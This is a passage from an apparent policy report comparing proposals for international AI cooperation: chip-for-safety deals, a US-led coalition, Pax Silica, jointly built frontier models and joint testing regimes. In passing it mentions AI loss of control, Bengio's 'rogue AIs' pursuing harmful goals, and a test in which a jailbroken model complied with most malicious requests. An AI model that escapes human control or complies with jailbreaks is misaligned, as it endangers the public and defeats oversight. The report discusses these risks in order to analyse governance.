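The plan also includes wider groups beyond this small circle. Countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could form a suppliers' group. They might share safe AI with countries that agreed to regulate it, and use export controls to enforce the deal, though Zelikow and colleagues took no position on this. China would be welcome in a broad suppliers' group if it created a safety institute. An international scientific panel, which already included China, would share knowledge even more widely.

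Cooperation between Britain and the United States is the core of the plan, and it turned out to be the weak point. Zelikow and colleagues recalled that the two countries worked closely on nuclear weapons during the Second World War, then fell out and later repaired the relationship. A milder falling-out over AI testing happened in autumn 2026, when American companies released models without giving them to AISI first. The plan has no rule to prevent that, because it relies on both governments wanting to cooperate.

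### Safety rules in exchange for chips

O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, took the name "Chips for Peace" from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to promote civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons. Under O'Keefe's plan, governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing, which should reveal nearly every company able to train a frontier model. New frontier models would be tested for dangerous abilities before release. Models without such abilities would fall outside the agreement, and clear rules would determine whether and how companies could release the dangerous ones.

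Member countries would negotiate the safety standards together but write them into their own laws. O'Keefe preferred this approach, doubting that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Experts from a central organisation would inspect each country's compliance, as the UN's nuclear agency does. Members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

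This is the closest any of the three plans comes to mutual checking, but the reviewers would examine a government's regulation and not necessarily the models. For example, a Japanese team might confirm that American regulators had tested every large model on time, but never get to run its own test attacks on one.

A country that broke the rules could be removed from the agreement and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe was therefore careful about what members should give away. A country that leaves loses its subsidised account or its computing time in someone else's data centre, but it can keep any model weights it has copied or chips it has received.

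Expulsion is a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but much less so to the United States, which designs most of them. Allies have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and O'Keefe put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced AI chip production at 90%. But it is hard to imagine the Netherlands or Taiwan using this leverage against the country that protects them. O'Keefe wanted procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, but did not design any.

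The plan also works best if private companies build the models and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe warned that governments might go easy on their national champions, or develop frontier models for their own security agencies. In the second case, an American inspector could be judging a model intended for the American armed forces.

### Amodei's coalition

The essay by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, starts with American law. A qualified outside body would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Amodei compares this to aviation, where regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Coalition members would adopt compatible rules so that developers would not face different requirements in each country. Regulators would learn from one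 another, and police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse.

Members would freely share chips and the equipment to make them, and would jointly keep both from adversaries. They would also defend one another, with AI and against an enemy's AI, by producing enough cyber defences, drones and classified computing power, and by sharing intelligence. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. For the United States, Amodei suggests measures such as banning the police from using fully autonomous weapons and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Since these would be new rules, the United States would need to adopt further safeguards before it qualified for the coalition it would lead.

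The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less natural partners that were prepared to meet its standards. Amodei wants to keep increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside, ideally until the whole world has joined. This avoids the fixed membership list that caused the D10 so much trouble. Members would also be tempted to relax the standards for a country with money or minerals.

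The essay leaves much about joint testing unsettled. Members would share chips, but Amodei does not promise them access to one another's models, so Canadian testers would have no right to examine an American one. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not explain who would decide whether a member had broken the rules. These questions were pressing by the time Amodei proposed a US-led coalition to leaders at the Evian lunch, because five days earlier the US government had cut their countries off from Anthropic's two best models.

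### Would a lead make democracies careful?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had argued for staying ahead of China a month earlier, in its paper *2028* (2026). It argued that if American and Chinese developers are level, each has a reason to release its next model before finishing safety tests, and governments hesitate to pass rules that might lose them the race. A secure lead would ease that pressure. Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

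The size of a coalition's lead determines how often it can pause for testing without falling behind. Suppose a coalition is three months ahead and stops work for two months to test each new model, while its rival never pauses and otherwise moves at the same speed. The coalition is one month ahead after the first pause and one month behind after the second. With an 18-month lead, it could pause eight times and be two months ahead.

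**Can democracies get such a lead?** In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Reaching the goal of a longer lead depended on tighter export controls and on stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The United States was already far ahead in chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet by July the Chinese model Kimi K3 rivalled the best public American models.

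Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. If so, closing the loopholes could widen the gap. But distillation requires only access to a model's answers, which is hard to prevent when the model has millions of users. Theft of the weights, which developers may be unable to prevent, could end a lead overnight. Ideas also spread when researchers publish and change jobs. A lead of a year or more is possible, but allied governments would be unwise to base their safety plans on it.

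A lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing one another, so they might not use the time for safety. When OpenAI gave AISI only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, its closest competitors were other American companies. Amodei's mandatory tests would help because they would apply to every large developer at once. Companies would then be careful mostly because the law required it, and the lead's main benefit would be to make that law easier to pass.

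Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that, under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about Chinese developers being ahead, but they don't show that close competition caused the difference, since the American developers faced the same competition.

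The argument is for a lead held by democracies, but the best models belong to companies in one of them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was signing supply-chain deals with European governments while restricting their access to frontier models. Even after it lifted the June directive, the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. An ally that helps deny chips to China but cannot examine the models shares the burden of maintaining the lead and has little influence over how anyone uses the extra time.

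Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead in AI. That may be true, since a country in a weak position has more to gain from an agreement. But Chinese leaders might refuse any deal that seemed designed to keep them in second place. The Cold War is only a limited guide. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement, and only did so after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

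The argument is most convincing where defenders can act quickly. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to find and exploit similar bugs. A few months' lead is useful in cybersecurity, but it would help much less against biological weapons, where, as Amodei acknowledges, attackers have a strong advantage.

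### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from much of this policy. Export controls limit the chips available to its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its models from imitation. A coalition that spread AI's benefits among its members would give the company more secure access to allied customers, whom it had to cut off in June 2026. Anthropic promised substantial money to support its proposals for US laws on testing and job losses.

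Other parts of the policy would cost Anthropic money. It would have to submit its models to outside testers, and the government could block a launch. A large developer can absorb those costs more easily than a small one, but the government's power to block a launch would still constrain Anthropic.

The company's interest is a reason to look for outside evidence on how well export controls work, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic does cite executives at leading Chinese developers who have complained that they lack computing power and blamed the controls. But Anthropic chose these examples, and how close Chinese models are to American ones is evidence that a shortage of chips has not held Chinese developers back as much as the argument requires.

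### A faster race

A coalition formed to stay ahead in AI could speed up the race it is supposed to make safer. If Chinese leaders see democracies pooling chips, intelligence and drones against them, they have a reason to spend more money on AI and less time on testing. Developers inside the coalition would also keep skipping safety precautions if they were unsure how far ahead they were. In the worst case, a country that expected to fall too far behind to catch up might attack before its rivals' advantage became decisive.

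Anthropic says China started its largest programmes to build up its chip industry years before the United States restricted exports, which suggests that a coalition would not be starting the race. It could still make the race worse, depending largely on which parts of the plan governments adopt. Amodei would have the same coalition run common safety tests and stockpile AI-powered drones, though only the drones would threaten anyone. Zelikow and colleagues would share military secrets within a small group and discuss safety in a larger one that China could join. Keeping the two separate seems wiser, since Chinese and American experts could then compare safety methods even while their governments prepared to defend themselves against each other.

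### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute welcomed Amodei's call for binding tests but not the plan for a closed coalition. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. Inspectors also need access to the places where the risks are, and those are not always in friendly countries. People are also more likely to obey rules they helped write. Nuclear weapons treaties bound rivals as well as friends for these reasons.

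Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on ways to verify what frontier developers are doing. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the testing standards. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Zelikow and colleagues had already given a reason for starting with a smaller group when they called the precedents for worldwide controls on biological and chemical weapons discouraging. Ryan acknowledges the difficulty, citing the 2001 collapse of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. The United States had rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan argues that slow negotiations should therefore begin early. But a ten-year process would be of little use for models that developers replace every few months, so some countries would have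 to act before the others agreed.

Testers in democracies can already examine some Chinese models. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download the weights. Such testing will become harder if Chinese developers keep more of their best models private, as Anthropic believes they are starting to do, and it has never worked for secret military systems. A coalition can therefore check many of the world's dangerous models, but it would need China's consent to check the rest.

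Ryan has the better argument about who writes the rules. A Kenyan hospital with weak cyber defences has to cope with whatever American developers release. Kenya has already contributed tasks to the international network's tests of AI agents, and a coalition could give countries like it a role in designing tests long before the UN reached an agreement.

### A coalition with China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, regards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, as a threat to human survival. On this view, a democratic coalition would gain nothing by reaching superintelligence first. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt AI progress until people know how to build such systems safely. The United States and China would probably have to lead it.

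MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The members of these coalitions had to see the same threat and believe they could defeat it together, but they didn't need to trust each other or share values.

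MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect because AI is not an obvious outside enemy. AI could also bring countries wealth and military power, which an invading army does not. In 2026, most complaints from American allies were about having too little access to frontier models. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer and hopes this happens early enough for governments to act.

The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the next few generations of AI will be. If careful testing can make them safe enough, a halt would give up medical and economic gains for little benefit. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an extra year of testing will not help much, and a lead would only determine which country lost control first. Amodei also thinks measures stricter than aviation-style tests may become necessary, perhaps soon, but he would wait for more evidence.

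Governments could prepare for both possibilities with some of the same tools. MIRI and O'Keefe would both use export controls and track where chips go. A system built to enforce safety rules among allies could later help enforce a halt if China joined.

### Pax Silica

The existing arrangement closest to these plans is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, describes its purpose as securing the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration, and the Hudson Institute (2026) lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the next two to sign. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined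 on 25 June. By August there were 25 signatories.

The group includes two monarchies, Qatar and the Emirates, so it is not limited to democracies. Countries seem to qualify by having something to offer the supply chain, and the group grew quickly as a result. It could not easily enforce Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression. Politics still affects who becomes a full member. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Taiwan had only guest status, although it is home to TSMC.

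On safety rules, Pax Silica departs from Amodei's plan. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration under the initiative. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that promote growth over strict regulation. Countries that take this commitment seriously will find it hard to adopt mandatory tests that can block releases. The declaration is also a reason for caution about the argument from a secure lead, because it shows a US-led coalition choosing to use its advantage for growth.

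The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, which came out of a Pax Silica meeting. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the ten countries' five proposed working groups, which cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and technology security. None is specifically for testing models, though the technology security group could deal with the theft of model weights.

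Funding is also uncertain. In March the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A planned cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, could receive up to $50 million. It would use AI to flag suspicious shipments and might help catch smuggled chips.

Members have joined without expecting access to the best models in return. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that the prevailing attitude among governments was to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted partners to help decide on controls rather than have Washington impose them.

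At least seven of the ten members of the international testing network, counting the EU, have signed the Pax Silica declaration. A sixth working group, on testing, could therefore draw on people who already know how to run the same test in several countries. For the group to examine frontier models, the United States would have to let its partners see them before release, which it has not yet promised to any group of countries.

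## Proposals to build frontier models jointly

Pax Silica offers its members more secure supplies of chips and minerals, but no access to the models that American companies build with them. Allied governments that want more control over frontier AI could build a model together, and researchers have proposed three ways to do so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls for a US-led partnership of governments and companies. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) calls for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a project of middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with substantial AI talent, money or computing power. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing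 Award for work on deep learning, also helped write the blueprint.

### Who pays and who can say stop

| | Belfield | Bengio | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The US, allied democracies and leading companies | Independent laboratories in several democracies | Middle powers, without the US or China |
| Who pays | Governments, technology companies and investors | Mostly governments | Members, in money, computing power, data or staff |
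| Where the computing power sits | In the US | At the laboratories, perhaps partly pooled | At a few core sites in member countries, linked to other data centres |
| Who holds the weights | The project, perhaps with copies for licensed bodies in member countries | Presumably each laboratory | The founding members decide; licensing is the working assumption |
| Who may stop a training run | The US government | Unsettled; an umbrella body sets safety standards | Unsettled; appointed managers answer to the members |
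| Who benefits | The US first, then allies and companies | Everyone, through safe applications | Members, equally or according to what they put in |

Belfield expects the computing cluster for a frontier model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars before long. Under Belfield's proposal, each ally would borrow for its own share, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI would join because they could profit. Belfield's precedent is the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money from allied governments. Those allies joined in three tiers, and the higher tiers got more of the technology and got it sooner. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

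The cluster would be in the United States, where American security agencies would vet the staff and guard the site. Allies could query the finished model over the internet, as ordinary customers do, or the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run it locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for something dangerous. Local copies would be much better for the allies, because an ally with only internet access to the model would be as exposed as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026.

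Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, majority vote or votes weighted by contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three for fear of deadlock or of being outvoted. The US would therefore decide after informing or consulting the others, who could complain or leave. A separate section of Belfield's paper, on controlling the supply of chips, describes a stronger safeguard, in which chips could not start a large training job until every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. If the partners built this lock into a joint cluster, a member such as Canada could block a training run it thought unsafe. The allies would probably have to contribute a lot of money to get the US to agree to this.

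Bengio's laboratories would exist solely to defend people against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not a human directs them. They would build safe AI systems that could counter a rogue one. They would share their progress with one another but keep most of it secret from everyone else, because attackers could study a published defence to find ways around it. Useful by-products, for example in medicine, would go to universities and companies.

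The laboratories would be independent of investors and governments. Investors want growth, which could push a laboratory to sell an AI that acts by itself when a more limited one would be safer. Governments want military or economic advantage. Under Bengio's proposal, governments would still provide most of the money, but the democracies would negotiate the terms together so that they could rule out such military or economic aims in advance.

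Bengio wants several laboratories so that no single government or site can misuse the result and one failure doesn't end the whole effort. If one of the democracies collapsed into authoritarian rule, the rest would have AI of similar strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face several equally capable systems elsewhere. Research also tends to go faster when a few groups try different approaches and borrow from each other.

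This reasoning depends on the laboratories staying roughly equal in capability. Each could train its own frontier model, which multiplies the cost, or they could all use one model, which would give them the same hidden faults. Bengio's essay suggests an umbrella body that might pool computing power, but gives no budget and doesn't choose between the two options. It also assumes that several good systems can contain one bad system of equal ability. That is plausible for a cyberattack, because defenders can repair their software, but much less plausible for a released biological virus.

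The middle powers in the blueprint would contribute proportionally, roughly as countries do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and could receive proportional access. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core sites than members, since a frontier project needs many good researchers in one place. They leave the founders to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. They expect members with different interests to struggle to agree on cutting anyone off, which should protect the smaller ones. The same disagreements could make it hard to halt a training run that some members considered dangerous and others urgent.

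### Can middle powers afford it?

To make the case for the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access or face worse terms, while one that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. They conclude that middle powers can avoid both risks only by building a frontier model together, and that they have enough computing power, talent and data between them to do it.

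Computing power is the most difficult part. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, about 7% as much. Europe is adding more. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each by 2027. Together these would provide over half a million chips if governments used them all for one purpose, but scientists and companies will want them for many others.

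Abecassis and colleagues also projected what the leading developers would spend:

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The blueprint bases these figures on one large training run and one large cluster from 2025, and assumes that past growth will continue at 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The training costs leave out salaries and cover only a single run, whereas a developer needs many experiments and failed attempts for each success. The blueprint acknowledges that the underlying data are unreliable and that some forecasts are much higher.

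Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gave a far larger estimate in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. Leicht said a competitive allied project would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

The two estimates are closer than they look. The four clusters in the blueprint's projection would cost about $40 billion in total, but a project that began buying in 2027 would face the higher prices of later years. If clusters kept growing at the blueprint's rate, the largest ones of 2027 to 2030 would cost about $145 billion. The rest of Leicht's figure has to cover staff, experiments and a larger margin for catching up. Leicht calls the figure a rough guess, but it is closer to the cost of a lasting frontier programme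 than the price of a single training run is.

American spending has also outgrown the blueprint. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues cited more than $300 billion of expected American investment for that year. By September 2026, Brookings, a Washington think tank, put that year's capital spending by just five American companies at over $700 billion and concluded that no coalition of middle powers could match it. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the five companies' total. The comparison is a little unfair to the project, because the companies' spending also has to cover serving hundreds of millions of customers.

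The countries could raise the money if they wanted to. Leicht told Reed that $500 billion was "not an absurd idea on paper" for Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea together. But a finance minister would be borrowing for a speculative venture that has no clear customers and that the United States might try to stop. Leicht doubted that any treasury would happily buy its share.

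Washington could most easily stop a project that excludes the US by blocking chip sales. According to the blueprint's notes, the project would in practice run on American chips. The US government has called Anthropic's Fable too dangerous for foreigners, so it would have little reason to let Europeans buy the hardware to build a similar model. Belfield thinks the allies' place in the chip supply chain gives them some leverage, but he calls a project without the Americans "very much a second-best alternative".

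### Talent, data and technical bets

In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They selected the 100 most-cited people who listed "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar in October 2025. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California would count towards the 87, so the figure measures how many people a project might invite home rather than how many already live in those countries. Citation counts also favour researchers with long careers and published work, while much of the practical knowledge of how to train a frontier model is a trade secret inside a few companies.

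Some of these researchers might join. The blueprint relies on good salaries, interesting work and unease about secretive companies to attract them. The June directive may have helped too, since it barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the company's best models. But Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, although it had plenty of chips and data. Governments working together may find it even harder to assemble such a team than Meta, one of the world's richest companies.

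New staff would also want the AI agents that now write much of the code at leading laboratories. Leicht told Reed that American agents are the best by a wide margin, and that researchers without them would work much more slowly. A project would need access to them until it could build its own. This problem barely existed when Bengio proposed the network in 2023.

Data is less of an obstacle. Most of a frontier model's training data is on the public internet, and the expensive remainder comes from experts who write and mark examples, such as a surgeon who corrects a model's advice. Middle powers could share the cost of this expert work, add data their governments hold, and license more from their companies. This would save money but is unlikely to put the project ahead, because American developers buy the same kind of expert work.

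The blueprint aims to make up for the shortage of chips with better methods. Members would share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, and then pursue advances in reasoning and reliability that don't depend on the most chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which built models fairly close to the best while spending less. They also expect hospitals, banks and other cautious customers to pay for an AI they can trust, even if it isn't the most capable.

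Later evidence partly supports the bet, since Kimi K3 rivalled the best public American models although China has far less computing power. But Anthropic attributes part of China's progress to distillation, which an allied government could hardly adopt as official policy. Kimi K3 is also free for anyone to download, and a country that can get nearly the best AI for free has less reason to spend billions building its own.

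*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a joint model is feasible but not very valuable. When it is large and progress is fast, a joint model would be extremely valuable, but it would also cost the most, and the United States would have the strongest motive to withhold chips. The blueprint works best between these extremes, when the gap is large enough to harm countries without a frontier model but small enough for a joint project to close.

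Abecassis and colleagues reply that free models are a poor basis for a country's defence. Licences can forbid military use, as Meta's does for most purposes, and governments may stop companies from releasing the weights of more dangerous systems. That is a good argument for having some capacity at home, but it doesn't show that the capacity has to be at the frontier. A country worried about losing access could keep a copy of today's best open model while it waits to see how the gap develops.

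### What shared computing has achieved

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which computing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, pool supercomputers and expertise to work on very large models for science and engineering. This shows that research institutions can cooperate across borders on large models with American participation, but the article doesn't report that the consortium has built a frontier model. Its scientific purpose also lets it avoid the disputes over military secrets and market share that a frontier project would have.

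In October 2026, Canada agreed to join EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) presented this as an alliance that does not depend on Washington. The programme is run independently of Washington, but its machines would still need American chips for AI work. EuroHPC could be a good base for a joint project because it already has rules for buying computers together and dividing up time on them.

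Countries can share the work of running a finished model more easily than the work of training one. *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes how laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing power so that people anywhere could use Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. A user's question might go to a machine in Switzerland, Austria or Singapore. Each question is a small, separate job, so it makes little difference where it is processed. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together.

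France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning as one way to loosen that requirement. Each centre trains on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the model. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. At that rate, a three-month training run would take five to seven months, and frontier models would have advanced by then. Frontier models are far larger than the one in the experiment, so the actual slowdown could be quite different.

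Supporters of joint development often mention CERN and Airbus. CERN shows that governments can share a machine none of them could afford alone, and can commit to it one generation at a time. But Belfield points out that particle physics has few military uses, so CERN's members had little reason to hide results from each other. Airbus is a closer comparison in one respect, because European governments built it to compete with a dominant American industry. However, an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

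### Delay, theft and another racer

Any government that pays for a project will want to host a data centre for the jobs and prestige. Bargaining over sites is expensive because it delays the project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Belfield's cluster for 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, fifty times as much power, so if losses grow in proportion to size, each year of delay could cost about $25 billion.

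Belfield proposes starting with a pilot on one American site. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. The blueprint relies on managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. The founders could also bargain over where a model is trained and where it is run. They could train it wherever a large power supply is available soonest, and promise the other members the data centres that will later run the model for their citizens.

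A joint project might also duplicate the work of Mistral, Cohere and the group of British companies that plans a national frontier model, and it would compete with them for chips and staff. Shared pre-training is a sensible response, since the members would do the most expensive stage once and leave their companies to adapt the result. Brookings proposes a looser arrangement in which countries pool particular parts of the work and buy equipment together. This would mean giving up a single joint model, but it could start sooner. Bengio accepts some duplication to avoid relying on one laboratory.

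Theft is a more serious objection, because each additional site and member brings more people who could steal the weights. If each of five sites independently had a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. If Bengio's laboratories shared all their advances, a spy would only have to get into the least careful one. Allies can also bring in spies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen.

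Private companies' security is not a high standard to meet, however. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND finding that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. A government project could do better with strict vetting, sealed rooms and a ban on personal phones, but these rules would slow the work and drive away some of the researchers the blueprint hopes to attract. Most members don't need their own copy of the weights, so the partners could keep them at one or two sites and give everyone else guaranteed access over a secure connection. This would bring back some of the dependence the project was meant to end, but members would depend on a body in which each has a vote.

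The three designs differ considerably in how much they might speed up the race. Bengio would forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. The blueprint promises members a stronger economy and stronger armed forces, so other countries would have reason to treat the project as a rival, however responsible its methods. Abecassis and colleagues hope the project would compete on safety and so encourage others to be more careful. A project that stayed slightly behind the frontier would add little pressure to the race, but its members would constantly be tempted to catch up.

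Belfield's partnership could merge the four or so leading Western competitors into one project, with enough of a lead over China to take time for safety tests. If the pilot went well, the newest chips would go first to the joint project, and eventually perhaps only to it, until the private developers had joined. But this would put the most powerful AI under a single management led by the US government. Belfield wants courts and Congress to oversee it, so the allies would be relying on American institutions to restrain an American president. Bengio wants laboratories in several countries because of this kind of risk.

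Belfield ranks the allied partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. The events of 2026 support the low feasibility ranking. The American government did not want allies to test new models before its own agencies had finished with them, so it seems unlikely to invite those allies to help build the next one.

### Is anyone ready to lead?

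Observers mention Britain most often. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other countries had shown interest after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them.

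That is an argument for Britain to bring governments together, which is much easier than paying for a frontier model. Britain's strength is in testing, and Kendall offered to share what AISI had learned. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control over AI, with the United States and China taking part. It would be awkward for Britain to ask Washington for that while leading a project to avoid relying on American technology.

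The EU has gone further on funding. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to create a European Future AI Lab with companies, so that they rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. It will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. By the blueprint's projection, that would not pay for one leading training run that year, but it could fund serious research on new methods, which the blueprint favors.

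Leicht criticizes efforts on this scale in *The Moonshot*, calling the debate over home-grown frontier AI "unserious" and complaining that EU institutions turn grand ambitions into badly underfunded research. He would prefer that middle powers make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain, and has argued in *Import Imperatives* that they should import frontier systems. The blogger guywj admires *The Moonshot* but worries in *The Future's Not Set* that such a high price becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

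Allies could set up a small laboratory and still pursue a full frontier project. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a failed attempt would leave behind trained engineers, good data and useful computers, and Belfield would also begin with a pilot. The European laboratory could serve as that pilot if its founders let Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea join. Agreement will be slow even inside Europe. Brookings notes that France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, which required far less money than building a frontier model and no decision about who could switch a model off.

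## How joint testing could work under different national rules

Joint testing is much easier to arrange than a joint frontier model because allies can test a model together without paying to build it. But someone still has to give the testers access, and someone has to respond to what they find. The existing arrangements and two of the proposed ones divide these jobs in very different ways.

| Arrangement | What is shared | Who grants access | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
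|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's work with OpenAI | Use of cybersecurity models | OpenAI, subject to US policy | NATO staff, mainly for usefulness | NATO and OpenAI | NATO as a customer, and OpenAI |
| AUKUS robot trial, 2023 | Vehicles, and findings about their weak points | The British and American governments | Australian scientists | The three governments | The governments that own the vehicles |
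| The Quad's farming research | Research money and reviewers | The four research agencies | Nobody tests for dangers | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies' accounts of their own practices | Each company | The company and any testers it picks | The public sees only the company's answers | The company |
| The Network's joint exercises | Methods, tasks and scores | Mostly nobody, since most of the models were free to download | Government institutes | The public, often without the models' names | The institutes, by improving their tests |
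| AISI's tests of American models | Unreleased models and findings | The developer, and in effect the White House | AISI | The developer, and the public in part | The developer |
| The EU's AI Act | Models, on demand | The developer, under legal compulsion | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission, and the developer if a case follows | The Commission, within the EU market |
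| Amodei's coalition (proposed) | Chips, economic benefits and defences | The developer, under each member's law | A government agency or licensed private testers | Unsettled | Each member's government |
| Middle powers' joint model (proposed) | One model and its costs | The founding members | Unsettled | Unsettled | Managers who answer to the members |

In most existing arrangements, testers must rely on somebody else to act on a bad result. The EU is the exception, because the Commission can both examine a model and restrict its sale. But these powers apply only in the EU market, and the Commission has not yet used the strongest of them. A joint scheme would have to connect testers in one country with decision makers in several others, who work under different laws.

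### What each government can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces part of the AI Act, gives two grounds for testing a model. The AI Office may check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if documents have not settled the matter, or investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries.

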